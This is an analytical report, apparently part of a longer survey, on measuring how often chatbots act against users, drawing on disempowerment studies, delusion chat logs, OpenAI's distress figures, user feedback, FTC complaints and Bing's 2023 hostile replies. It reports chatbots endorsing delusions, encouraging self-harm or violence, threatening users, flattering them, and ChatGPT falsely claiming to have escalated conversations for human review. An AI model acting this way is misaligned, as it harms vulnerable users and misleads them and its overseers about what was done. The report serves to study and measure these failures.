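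Training may help explain why Claude goes along with users. Developers often train a chatbot with a preference model, which scores replies by how likely people are to prefer them. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited a disempowering reply, sampled 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used a preference model to pick the best. Choosing the highest-scoring replies didn't much change how often they were disempowering, so on this test the preference model did little to encourage or discourage taking over people's judgment. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential higher than average.

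### Whether this is acting against the user

Anthropic stresses that users "are not being passively manipulated". They ask for verdicts and scripts, and Claude provides them. A model that tells people with opposite beliefs that they are both right doesn't seem to be steering anyone toward a hidden goal of its own.

But someone who asks whether her neighbors are spying on her presumably wants the truth, even if she hopes for a particular answer. If a model tells her, with no evidence, that it is 100% certain they are, it has failed her, and she could lose friends or her job as a result. Severe reality distortion is therefore a strong candidate for acting against the user, whatever causes it.

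Deciding for users is harder to classify. People often defer to doctors and accountants, and Sharma and colleagues accept that deference isn't harmful in itself. In one example from their preference-model test, an overwhelmed user who had a report due at five and hadn't eaten by one asked the model to "just decide for me". The grader counted one reply as disempowering because it told the user to eat immediately and then work for 45 minutes. It approved of another that gave much the same advice but ended by asking what sounded more doable. The preference model scored the first reply higher, and I suspect many tired people would prefer it too.

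The classifier's instructions raise a similar problem. One of their examples of severe value judgment distortion potential is a user who asks more than 40 times whether they are a good person. The example doesn't include Claude's answers, which might all have been sensible. The rates for values and actions therefore combine Claude's behavior with its users' behavior, so adding them to a count of models acting against users would be a mistake.

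### The rise during 2025

The trend data come from 563,612 conversations that users rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Moderate and severe potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Among the amplifying factors, vulnerability rose the most, and moderate vulnerability appeared in about 4% of rated conversations by November. Signs of distorted beliefs rose to about 1% by August, then fell partway back.

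The rise began at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the new models may not have caused it. The rates climbed over several months instead of jumping when the models came out, and Anthropic reports that sycophancy has been declining from one generation of Claude to the next. Perhaps more vulnerable people started using Claude, or existing users grew more comfortable confiding in it.

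The mix of rated conversations may also have changed. Suppose that 30 of every 1,000 rated conversations are risky and 400 are about code. If Claude gets better at coding and users rate only half as many of those conversations, the risky share rises from 3% to 3.75%, even though there are still 30 risky conversations. Software conversations did become a smaller part of the rated sample, but this can't be the whole explanation because the rates also rose within the riskiest topics.

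The data can't separate these causes. Running a deployment simulation on both an older and a newer Claude would help isolate the model's contribution.

### Chat logs from people who suffered delusions

A random sample contains few severe cases, and privacy rules stopped Sharma and colleagues from reading the ones they found. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) instead collected complete logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using a chatbot. Many of them belonged to a support group, and some had been the subjects of news stories. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. One of the 19 died by suicide.

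The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes, each describing something that a user or chatbot might do in a message. A Gemini model then applied the codes to every message. These are some of the results:

| Behavior | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Chatbot shows some form of sycophancy | more than 70% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% of chatbot messages |
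| Chatbot restates what the user said | 36.3% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot implies that it is conscious or has feelings | 21.2% of chatbot messages |
| User shows delusional thinking | 15.5% of user messages |

The sycophancy figure is weaker evidence of harm than it seems, because it counts restating what the user said, which good listeners also do. The labels are also imperfect. On a sample of 560 messages, Gemini agreed with the majority of human raters 78% of the time. For the most sensitive codes, two researchers read every flagged message and confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged for suicidal thoughts and 82 of the 133 flagged for violent ones.

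When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 10%. When they expressed violent thoughts, it discouraged violence in 17% of cases and encouraged it in 33%, although one passage of the paper gives 17% for encouragement. Each percentage is based on fewer than a hundred messages, but the cases where the chatbot encouraged harm are among the clearest on record of a chatbot acting against its user's interests.

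In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) analysed the logs of the same 19 people and found that the chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages, compared with 15.3% of the users' messages. They then fitted a statistical model in which each delusional message makes later ones more likely, with an effect that fades over time. Users influenced the chatbot strongly but briefly, while its influence on them was weaker and lasted longer. Averaged over the conversations, the chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest effect, roughly tripling the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion.

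A user may introduce a delusion and the chatbot may then sustain it, which makes it harder to argue that the model only did what the user asked. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that such patterns can't prove causation. If a conversation is about a secret mission for an hour, the user and the chatbot will both produce delusional messages throughout, regardless of who is influencing whom.

Most of the chats whose model the researchers could identify were with GPT-4o, which is now old. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested newer models on 677 conversation histories from 18 users who reported delusional spirals, and found that the newer models still show the same kinds of behavior.

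### Why the logs can't give a prevalence

These percentages can't be used to estimate how often chatbots feed delusions in ordinary use, or how many people this has happened to. Moore and colleagues recruited people because they had been harmed and left out logs that showed no delusions, so all 19 logs contain delusions by design.

The logs also can't show how dangerous a particular behavior is. In 18 of the 19, the chatbot implied that it had feelings or was conscious. Suppose a service has 100 million users, 10,000 of whom develop delusions, and the chatbot makes such claims to 95% of those 10,000 and to 5% of everyone else. About 5 million people would see the claims, but only 9,500 of them, or 0.2%, would have delusions. To find out whether the claims are a warning sign, researchers would need to apply the same codes to the logs of people who came to no harm.

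The logs do show a weakness in Anthropic's figures. The average participant had about 250 conversations and exchanged more than 20,000 messages, but the median conversation had 14. A random sample of a large service's traffic would rarely include more than one of a participant's conversations, and that one might look only mildly odd. Sharma and colleagues published their classifier's instructions, so other researchers could run it on logs like these, one conversation at a time. If it rated few of the conversations as severe, the rate of one in 1,300 would be a very poor measure of how many people are in a spiral.

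## Published figures on users in distress and how models respond to them

OpenAI has also published estimates that count people, which are a better guide than a sample of conversations to how many people are in trouble. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), it estimated that in a given week 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% seem unusually attached to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first group would be about 560,000 people and each of the others about 1.2 million.

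These figures describe users, so someone who tells ChatGPT that he has planned his suicide counts toward the 0.15% whether the model urges him to call a helpline or helps him with the plan. Only in the second case would the model be acting against its user.

### What OpenAI reported

OpenAI published the estimates in October 2025, along with evidence that an update to GPT-5 had improved ChatGPT's replies:

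| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Acceptable replies on hard tests, before and after the update | 27%, 92% | 77%, 91% | 50%, 97% |
| Estimated fall in failing replies in real use | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

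An automated grader produced the test scores in the third row. Psychiatrists and psychologists separately reviewed more than 1,800 replies, but OpenAI published only how much better the new model did than GPT-4o, not how many of the new model's replies the clinicians found acceptable. Two clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, so a difference of a point or two between models is far smaller than the disagreement among experts about what a good reply is.

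The fourth row comes closest to what a user would want to know, but it has no baseline. A 65% fall could mean failures dropped from 20% of replies to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%.

Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reported that millions of people were sending such messages each week. That is plausible but not certain, because one person can belong to several groups. The total could be anywhere from 0.15% of users (1.2 million people), if the groups overlap completely, to 0.37% (3 million), if they don't overlap at all.

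OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gave a new total of 900 million weekly users in February but no new shares of users in distress. If the old shares still applied to the 1.2 billion weekly users of September 2026, 840,000 people a week would show possible signs of psychosis or mania. But OpenAI warned from the start that the shares might change materially as its definitions, methods and users changed.

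### From users in distress to failed replies

The rate of misconduct here is the share of messages that show distress multiplied by the share of replies to those messages that fail. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If 2% of the replies to those messages were bad, 0.001% of all replies, or one in 100,000, would be failures of this kind. At the mid-2025 volume of 2.5 billion messages a day, 1.25 million messages a day would show these signs, and 25,000 of them would get a bad reply.

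If failures are independent, someone who sends seven such messages in a week has about a 13% chance of getting at least one bad reply. If all 1.2 million people in the suicide group did so, about 160,000 would get at least one that week.

The 2% is invented, but a failure rate from a hard test would not be a sound replacement. ABC7's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) made roughly that substitution when it reported that ChatGPT fails to direct people to crisis helplines 9% of the time. The 9% is the share of replies that failed OpenAI's hard test, which doesn't measure ordinary use. The test also covers everything OpenAI wants from a reply, not just whether it mentions a helpline.

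Dividing a measured rate of bad replies by the share of distressed messages gives a meaningful failure rate only if someone has judged both the messages and the replies in the same sample. Williams and colleagues put the rate of GPT-5.4 replies that encouraged harmful dependence or manipulated the relationship at 32.1 per 100,000, while OpenAI estimated in October that 30 of every 100,000 messages showed heightened attachment. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an impossible failure rate of 107%. The two figures cover different months and models, and a model can also encourage dependence in reply to a message that shows no attachment.

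### Why test scores don't give live failure rates

OpenAI built these tests around cases where its existing models weren't yet giving ideal answers (OpenAI, *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). The cases are typically very long conversations that already contain bad replies from earlier models (OpenAI, *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum*, 2025). The new model has to recover from those replies as well as respond to the user.

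If 1% of real conversations about suicide were as hard as those in the test, and the model failed in 9% of those and 0.1% of the rest, its overall failure rate would be about 0.19%, roughly a fiftieth of its rate on the test. If half were that hard, the overall rate would be about 4.6%. The test score would be the same in both cases, so we can't determine from it which overall rate is closer to the truth.

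This way of choosing cases also exaggerates progress. Older models are bound to do badly on a test made from their own failures, and the test contains few of the new mistakes a later model might make. On the psychosis and mania test, the share of failing replies fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%, but OpenAI estimated a drop of 65% in real use.

The tests also change. In October, OpenAI gave the August 2025 version of GPT-5 a score of 51% for emotional reliance, and two weeks later it gave the same version 69%.

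Test scores and live measurements sometimes move in opposite directions. GPT-5.1 Instant failed the mental health test about twice as often as the model it replaced (11.7% against 5.6%), but early measurements on real users suggested a slight improvement, with low statistical confidence. GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on the emotional reliance test but better with real users, with high statistical confidence.

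OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for its August 2026 update, describes a test in which a simulated user talks to the model at length about self-harm. The share of replies that broke OpenAI's rules rose from 3.3% with the previous model to 9.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol. In trials on real users, OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies, and it said it would investigate the difference between the two results.

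The live result is evidence against a large increase in bad replies, but much weaker evidence against a small one. A trial with a million messages would include about 500 that showed signs of suicidal thoughts. If 2% of the replies to those messages were bad, there would be ten bad replies, and a rise to 15 could easily be due to chance.

### How the definition changes the rate

About a third of adults who use generative AI have used it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with their mental health, according to a survey described in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026). That share is about 200 times OpenAI's figure for suicidal planning, but both could be right because most people who want advice on coping with stress are not in crisis.

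Smaller differences in wording also affect what the figures count. OpenAI's figure for the share of users with suicidal planning or intent counts only explicit signs, while its figure for the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. Someone who only hints at suicide would therefore add to the second figure but not the first.

The time window can change a rate just as much. If 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning each week, the share over a year could be anywhere from 0.15%, if they are the same people every week, to 7.8%, if they are different people each week. The weekly figure alone isn't enough to narrow that range. The same problem affects OpenAI's statistics on teenagers. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reported that fewer than 2% chat for more than three hours straight. If that is the share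 on a typical day, the share who do it at least once a year could be far higher.

The figures also depend on the threshold for flagging someone. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false flags to catch a useful share of real cases, and false flags can distort the share of users much more than the share of messages. In mid-2025 the average weekly user sent about 25 messages a week. If a classifier judged each message separately and wrongly flagged one in 100,000, it would add 0.001 percentage points to the share of messages flagged, a tenth of OpenAI's 0.01% for psychosis and mania. But it would wrongly flag about 0.025% of users, more than a third of OpenAI's 0.07% for the same category.

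All this makes it hard to compare companies. Anthropic's rate of severe vulnerability, about one in 300 Claude.ai conversations, is more than twice OpenAI's rate of suicidal planning, 0.15% of users, but we can infer almost nothing from this about which company's users are in more distress.

### Comparison with illness rates and hospital records

Some users would be ill even if chatbots didn't exist, so OpenAI's percentages alone can't show that ChatGPT harms anyone. If 1% of users had an episode of psychosis or mania each year and each episode lasted four weeks, about 0.08% would be in an episode at any given time, slightly more than OpenAI's 0.07%. To find out whether ChatGPT adds to the total, researchers would need the rate of illness among similar people who don't use it, measured with the same definition and time window.

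Hospitals can at least confirm who is ill. Zachary Bergson and colleagues searched the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 cases of psychosis linked to chatbot use, or 0.013% of patients (Psychiatric News, *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode*, 2026). Another 28 patients had delusions about AI but no record of using it.

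In 18 of the 28 linked cases, the chatbot worsened existing symptoms, but it rarely set off new ones. In six, the delusions were about the chatbot. Seventeen of these 28 patients were having their first episode of psychosis, compared with about eight of the 28 patients who had delusions about AI without using it. Co-author Julia Sheffield, a psychologist, suggested that people in the early stages are especially vulnerable because they are desperate to understand what is happening to them.

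OpenAI's 0.07% and the Vanderbilt study's rate measure different things, so the fivefold gap between them doesn't show that OpenAI's figure is too high. OpenAI counts users who show signs of illness in one week, whatever the cause. The Vanderbilt study counts patients whose illness clinicians connected to a chatbot over more than three years. It would miss people who never sought treatment there and patients whose chatbot use nobody recorded. Its denominator also includes patients who never used a chatbot. If only a quarter of all the patients used one, the rate among users would be about 0.05%.

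Of the 28 cases, 24 came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a notably sycophantic model, in May 2024. If cases had been spread evenly over the study period, about 16 would have come after that date. The excess is consistent with GPT-4o being the cause, but chatbot use was also growing quickly, and clinicians may have started asking about it more often. The study covered only one medical center, and nobody has clinically validated the scale it used to classify cases.

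Danish researchers ran a similar search through the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, PsyPost reported. The records came from a regional service for about 1.4 million people, so it is clearer which population the patients represent. But medical notes seldom include the conversation itself, so they can show that a patient got worse while using a chatbot, but usually not whether its replies were at fault.

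### What outsiders can check

Outside researchers can test how models respond to distress by writing the users' messages themselves. Transluce, an independent research group, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between people in crisis and 77 versions of AI systems. OpenAI and Anthropic gave it anonymized information about how real users seek support, which made the simulations more realistic. In August 2026, Transluce reported that newer models respond much better to obvious crises but still sometimes struggle with less clear-cut requests, such as role-play about suicide. Psychiatric News reported in March on another study, in which every version of ChatGPT tested gave inappropriate replies to psychotic messages at a rate the researchers considered unacceptable in a clinical setting.

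These tests can compare how well models respond to the same messages, but they can't measure how often real users send such messages. Stamatis and Hull (2026) criticize existing safety tests for this, and they audited more than 20,000 real conversations with a chatbot designed for mental health support. Their approach is better suited to measuring how often a chatbot fails in real use. However, Stamatis works for Slingshot AI, which makes the chatbot, so someone else would need to repeat the audit to get an independent result.

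A dispute over ChatGPT's alerts to parents shows how hard it is to check a safeguard from outside. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes tests on more than a dozen new teenage accounts, each linked to a parent's. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, and no parent account received an alert. According to Phoenix (凤凰网), OpenAI replied that the tests didn't accurately reflect its safeguards, because alerts can take hours to become active after a parent links an account. Common Sense Media, the nonprofit behind the institute, answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. OpenAI could settle the dispute by publishing how many alerts its system should have sent, how many it sent and how long they took. The institute lists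 missed and delayed alerts among the things outsiders still don't know.

Lawsuits may eventually reveal some internal records. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him to take his own life. A California court has since coordinated mental health cases against the company. OpenAI asks people to reserve judgment, saying initial filings often leave out important circumstances.

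If such a case revealed how many of one user's messages OpenAI's classifiers had flagged, the number would help show whether the classifiers can recognize someone in danger, using a case OpenAI didn't choose. Like the chat logs of people who suffered delusions, it couldn't show how common such cases are. It also wouldn't show that anyone had stepped in. Soon after launching GPT-5, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, to protect users' privacy.

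To check OpenAI's rates properly, an outsider would need its definitions, its sample sizes and the results of testing its classifiers on ordinary traffic. The most useful addition would be a table of how many messages in one random sample showed each kind of distress and how many of those got a bad reply. OpenAI could publish that without releasing any conversations.

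## Ratings, repeated requests and complaints as evidence of misbehavior

Users also give feedback on models, both explicitly and implicitly. Explicit feedback is a deliberate evaluation, such as a thumbs up or down, an app review or a complaint to a regulator. Researchers infer implicit feedback from what the user does next, such as rewording a question, asking for another answer or giving up. Both kinds usually reveal misbehavior only if the user notices that something is wrong. If a model opened twelve invoices and said it had checked all sixty, the user might well click thumbs up without knowing the claim was false.

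### Thumbs up and thumbs down

Most replies never get a rating. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, a 2023 study of a Meta chatbot, covers about 2.8 million replies. Users gave a thumbs up to 2.6% of them and a thumbs down to 2.2%, and 69% of users never rated anything. Users most often gave a thumbs down because a reply was nonsensical (1.04% of all replies) or off topic (0.85%), and rarely because it was inappropriate (0.1%). These ratings are better evidence of nonsense than of deception, because a user who believes a lie has no reason to mark it down.

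The people who rate replies may also differ from those who don't. *Working with AI* (2025), a Microsoft study of its Copilot chatbot, warns that users doing some kinds of task may be more critical than others, so its researchers also had a model judge whether Copilot had completed each task. If programmers mark down one bad reply in ten and people seeking personal advice mark down one in a hundred, the programmers' problems will look ten times as common even when both groups get the same number of bad replies.

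People's reasons for giving feedback matter too. In a survey of 526 ChatGPT users for *Constraining Participation* (2024), 94 said they had given feedback to comment on their particular use of ChatGPT, and 32 said they had done so to express social or ethical concerns about it.

### When harmful replies are popular

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that users had liked in trials, but had to withdraw it within days because it was too sycophantic. Models are trained to write replies that score well on a mixture of reward signals, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a signal based on users' thumbs up and down. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

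Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers and how much they used ChatGPT. The results seemed good, as did those of most automated tests. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because the users in the trial approved of the update.

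OpenAI finished rolling out the new model on Friday, April 25. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, the company could see the problem from its monitoring, which included user feedback. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". So user feedback contributed to the mistake and also helped OpenAI discover it.

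OpenAI didn't publish the ratings, but an average can easily rise while the worst replies get worse. Suppose 80% of ratings for the old model are positive. For the new model, 82% are positive across 99% of rated replies, but in the other 1% it does something so bad that everyone clicks thumbs down. The new average is about 81.2%, so the update looks like an improvement.

People often don't realize they are being harmed, so they may not dislike it as that example assumes. In the rated Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, approval was above average for all three kinds of distortion potential, whatever the topic. It was also above average when users showed signs of having actually adopted a false belief, but well below average when there were signs that Claude had distorted their values or actions.

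The low ratings for distorted actions are less informative than they seem, because regret was usually part of the definition and the researchers had therefore largely selected unhappy users. The high ratings from people who had come to believe something false are more worrying, because the definition didn't require those people to be pleased. But each rating applied to a whole conversation, so a user might have given a thumbs up because Claude fixed her spreadsheet, even if it then encouraged her suspicions about her brother. We also don't know how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

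### Corrections and rewording

Users give feedback without submitting a rating when they reword a request, point out a mistake or ask for something the model left out. Estimates of how common this is depend heavily on what researchers count as feedback. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, which labeled 17% as negative feedback, 1% as positive and 82% as neutral. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) labeled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in the user's second message in 30 of them. The tiny sample and the broad definition, which included any rewording or request for missing detail, probably explain much of the difference. The model used in the second study to detect feedback automatically found only 36% of it, and 61% of what it flagged was correct.

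Negative feedback does contain information about quality. Peng and colleagues trained a reward model, which scores replies, on filtered WildChat messages. On one test of whether such models can pick out correct answers, it scored 65.6%, compared with 60.6% to 64.4% for eight conventional reward models. On another widely used test, it did worse than most of the eight. Liu and colleagues found that using the content of complaints improved a model's answers to short questions but not to longer, more complex ones.

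Some users complain when the model is right. Among roughly 186,000 pieces of feedback, Peng and colleagues found 572 cases in which users objected to a justified refusal. When they left those cases uncorrected and retrained a smaller version of the reward model, its score for preferring justified refusals fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. Praise can also be misleading, as Liu and colleagues found users praising models for complying with requests that the models should have refused.

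Disagreement seems to provoke users more than error does. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, took 1,777 WildChat conversations in which the model had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed, and checked whether the user's next message disputed the reply. A language model judged whether the reply's position was correct:

| | Users who pushed back when the model was right | Users who pushed back when the model was wrong |
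|---|---|---|
| Model disagreed with the user | 19.3% | 23.8% |
| Model agreed with the user | 7.2% | 12.2% |

Users pushed back less when a model wrongly agreed with them than when it rightly disagreed. A developer that treated pushback as a sign of error would therefore encourage sycophancy. The effect of correctness is uncertain, because Huang hadn't planned this comparison and the two language models that labeled replies as correct or incorrect agreed only moderately. Correctness mattered more under the second model's labels. After a disagreement, 14% of users pushed back when the reply was right and 27% when it was wrong.

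Many dissatisfied users carry on without complaining. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) used 107 ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the replies that dissatisfied them, and tested whether programs could identify those replies from the user's next message. These programs rank messages by how dissatisfied they seem, and are scored on average precision, which measures how well they put the true cases near the top. The best program scored about 33%, compared with 17.8% for random guessing. It scored 32% when it read only ChatGPT's reply, so the user's next message added very little for this program.

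### Regenerated answers and abandoned chats

Regenerating an answer takes less effort than explaining what was wrong with it, but it makes the user's reason less clear. A bakery owner might regenerate a slogan because she wants ten to choose from, or a tax answer because she doubts it. Other users regenerate to get past a refusal. Analysts can learn more by comparing the answers. If two replies to the same tax question contradict each other, at least one is wrong, whatever the user thought of them.

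Abandoned chats are even harder to interpret, since people leave when they are satisfied, fed up or interrupted. In a small study for *MonitrLLM* (2026), participants reported failures in 30% of conversations with follow-up messages and 12% of those without. Follow-ups were a warning sign, but most conversations that had them had no reported failure. Because 61.5% of conversations had follow-ups, about a fifth of all reported failures were in conversations where the user asked once and left. Huang also found that people were somewhat more likely to leave after the model disagreed with them, so counting departures or pushback against a model can penalize it for honesty.

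### What users notice

Even people who are looking for problems miss many of them. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people evaluated an assistant's plans for everyday decisions such as buying a car or booking a trip. Each person saw three plans, two of which broke a stated requirement, and the requirements stayed on the screen. Participants later said they had noticed the specific problem in 50% of the faulty plans. The figure was 40% for those whose assistant had first asked about their preferences, but the difference could be due to chance.

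The questions had a clearer effect on what people accepted. Participants accepted 52% of the faulty plans unchanged when the assistant had asked questions and 39% when it hadn't. Yet the people who had answered questions were more satisfied. About four in five participants said they always or often checked details when working with AI.

In a pilot study with 21 people, six identified a broken requirement, but only one identified a factual error, a claim that contradicted its linked source. People using a chatbot at home, who haven't been asked to evaluate anything, would probably catch both less often.

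But users can also catch faults that automated graders overlook. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) collected 1,000 replies that real users had criticized and asked two models to improve them. The larger model fixed the user's complaint in 89% of cases when given the complaint and 70% when not. The smaller model fixed it in 53% and 26%. The researchers then asked a stronger model to choose the better version in cases where only the one written with the complaint had fixed the problem. It chose the fixed version 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller.

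These percentages are uncertain because human checkers often disagreed with the automated verdict on whether a real complaint had been resolved. Agreement was much higher on a separate set of replies that the researchers had deliberately damaged. On that set, simulated feedback raised the larger model's success rate from 86% to 96% and the smaller model's from 43% to 78%.

Feedback is most useful for failures users notice and dislike. It should work well for ignored instructions, missing details, code that won't run, lost files and open insults. A sudden change in a model's personality also stands out, because millions of people can compare it with the version they used the day before. Feedback works poorly for false claims users can't check and for agreement they enjoy.

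### Support tickets and the Brooks transcripts

A support ticket can include context that a thumbs down lacks, but someone has to read it. In May 2025, ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks over several weeks that the fate of the world depended on him and that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, analyzed more than a million words of the transcripts with Brooks's permission. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes what happened when Brooks realized that none of it was true and tried to report it.

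When Brooks told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know, it answered that it was escalating the conversation for internal review. He asked whether that was true, and it said that his distress had triggered an automatic flag and that it had added a manual one. Hours later it told him that the conversation was awaiting human review as a serious incident. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't trigger a human review and can't see whether automatic systems have flagged a conversation.

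Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, describing severe psychological harm and offering the transcripts. After an automated exchange, he got instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him. When he objected, support replied that chatbots can make things up and encouraged him to click thumbs down on bad answers. He tried a third time, with files of excerpts, and did not get a better result. His complaints apparently never reached the right people. Adler found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, so software could have identified the problem.

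A false promise to escalate can also keep a complaint from being counted, since a user who believes ChatGPT has already reported the problem has little reason to report it too. Brooks may not be the only user who received such a promise. A user in Pennsylvania told the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, that ChatGPT had falsely claimed to be contacting human support every hour and to have saved the user's writing.

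### Complaints to regulators

That complaint was one of 93 about ChatGPT that the FTC received in about a year, according to Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’*. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time, or roughly 7.5 million for each complaint. Many users live outside the United States and would have no reason to contact the FTC. The 93 also include complaints about trouble canceling subscriptions and scams run by fake ChatGPT sites, which the model didn't cause.

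FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* later reported about 200 complaints against major AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Some people had confused xAI with unrelated cryptocurrency services. Others objected to usage limits or to how companies handled their data. One complaint in FedScoop's *Responsive Complaints* (2025) concerns private ChatGPT conversations that became accessible through shared links. Neither outlet could verify the complaints. The FTC doesn't respond to each one, but uses them to decide where to investigate and to warn consumers about fraud.

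Several complainants relied on the chatbot's confession. One said ChatGPT had admitted that it was programmed to deceive users, and the Pennsylvania user said it had admitted putting the brand before customers' well-being. These confessions are very weak evidence of a hidden agenda, since a chatbot that makes up an escalation to please an upset user can make up a motive for the same reason. The claim about the unsaved files is much stronger because the user received mostly blank documents and fragments.

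People can also complain about losing the more harmful product. Some wrote to the FTC because OpenAI had removed GPT-4o, a notably sycophantic model, and one described severe anxiety after losing it. Their distress may have been real, but a regulator that only counted complaints could conclude that OpenAI should have kept the model.

Still, complaints sometimes reveal harm that the user hasn't recognized. A mother in Utah reported that ChatGPT was advising her delusional son not to take his medication and telling him that his parents were dangerous. He might have given all those replies a thumbs up. App reviews, some of which allege harassment by chatbots, are less likely to include such cases because users write most of them.

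CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported in October 2026 that the FTC had demanded information from both companies. This gives the agency a better source of information than complaints.

### From complaints to harms

To estimate how many harms lie behind each complaint, a regulator would need to know how many people drop out at every step. Suppose that 30% of harmed users notice the harm, half of those blame the model, and 2% of those complain. Then 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.02 = 0.003 of harmed users complain, so one complaint represents about 333 harms. All three percentages are invented, and other plausible choices give wildly different answers:

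| Invented assumptions | Notice | Blame the model | Complain | Harms per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30% | 50% | 2% | 333 |
| Fewer notice | 5% | 50% | 2% | 2,000 |
| Fewer complain | 30% | 50% | 0.1% | 6,667 |
| All three high | 50% | 75% | 10% | 27 |
| All three low | 5% | 25% | 0.1% | 80,000 |

Thirty complaints could therefore represent 800 harms or 2.4 million. The experiment by Zheng and colleagues gives some idea of the first step, since people noticed 40% to 50% of broken requirements but only one in 21 noticed a factual error. The other two steps are guesses. The calculation also assumes that every complaint is true, and if half are mistaken, the number of harms per complaint falls by half.

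The percentages also differ by type of harm, so complaints are a poor guide to which problems are most common. Suppose everyone notices an insult, and 95% blame the model for it. Suppose 5% notice a false claim the model makes about its work, and 80% of those blame the model. If 2% of the people who blame the model complain in each case, ten complaints about insults would represent about 530 insults, and ten about false claims would represent 12,500 false claims.

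Trends in complaints are also unreliable unless the share of affected users who complain stays constant. If news coverage of Brooks's case raised that share from 2% to 4%, complaints would double even if ChatGPT's behavior hadn't changed.

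## Hostile, threatening and manipulative messages to users

Users notice insults and threats more easily than other kinds of misconduct, and often publish them. In the best-known cases since 2023, a user posted a screenshot and the developer later explained what had happened. Manipulation is harder to notice, and the best evidence of it comes from researchers who looked for it in companion apps, which simulate a friend or partner.

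### Bing, February 2023

Microsoft announced a chatbot for its search engine, Bing, on February 7, 2023, and gave a limited group access. Within about a week, users were posting hostile replies from the chatbot. *Bing* (Willison, 2023) takes its headline from one: "I will not harm you unless you harm me first." *Microsoft Responds to Feedback About Creepy AI* (Newman) quotes another, in which the chatbot accused a user of trying to deceive, confuse and annoy it, and added, "I have been a good Bing."

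Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first week of testing, blamed hostile replies on sessions of 15 or more questions. It suggested that very long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Microsoft thought most users would never see this because it took a lot of prompting. The post gave no rate for hostile replies. It did report that 71% of ratings on Bing's AI-powered answers were positive, but that figure is almost no use for estimating how often rare threats occur.

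Microsoft then limited sessions to five questions, as Tech Wire Asia reported in *Why is Microsoft limiting Bing chatbot to only five questions per session?* It later raised the limit from six turns to ten, according to Windows Central's *Everything new for Bing*. A limit like this prevents failures that need a long conversation, whatever their cause, but it also prevents useful long conversations.

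### Gemini, November 2024

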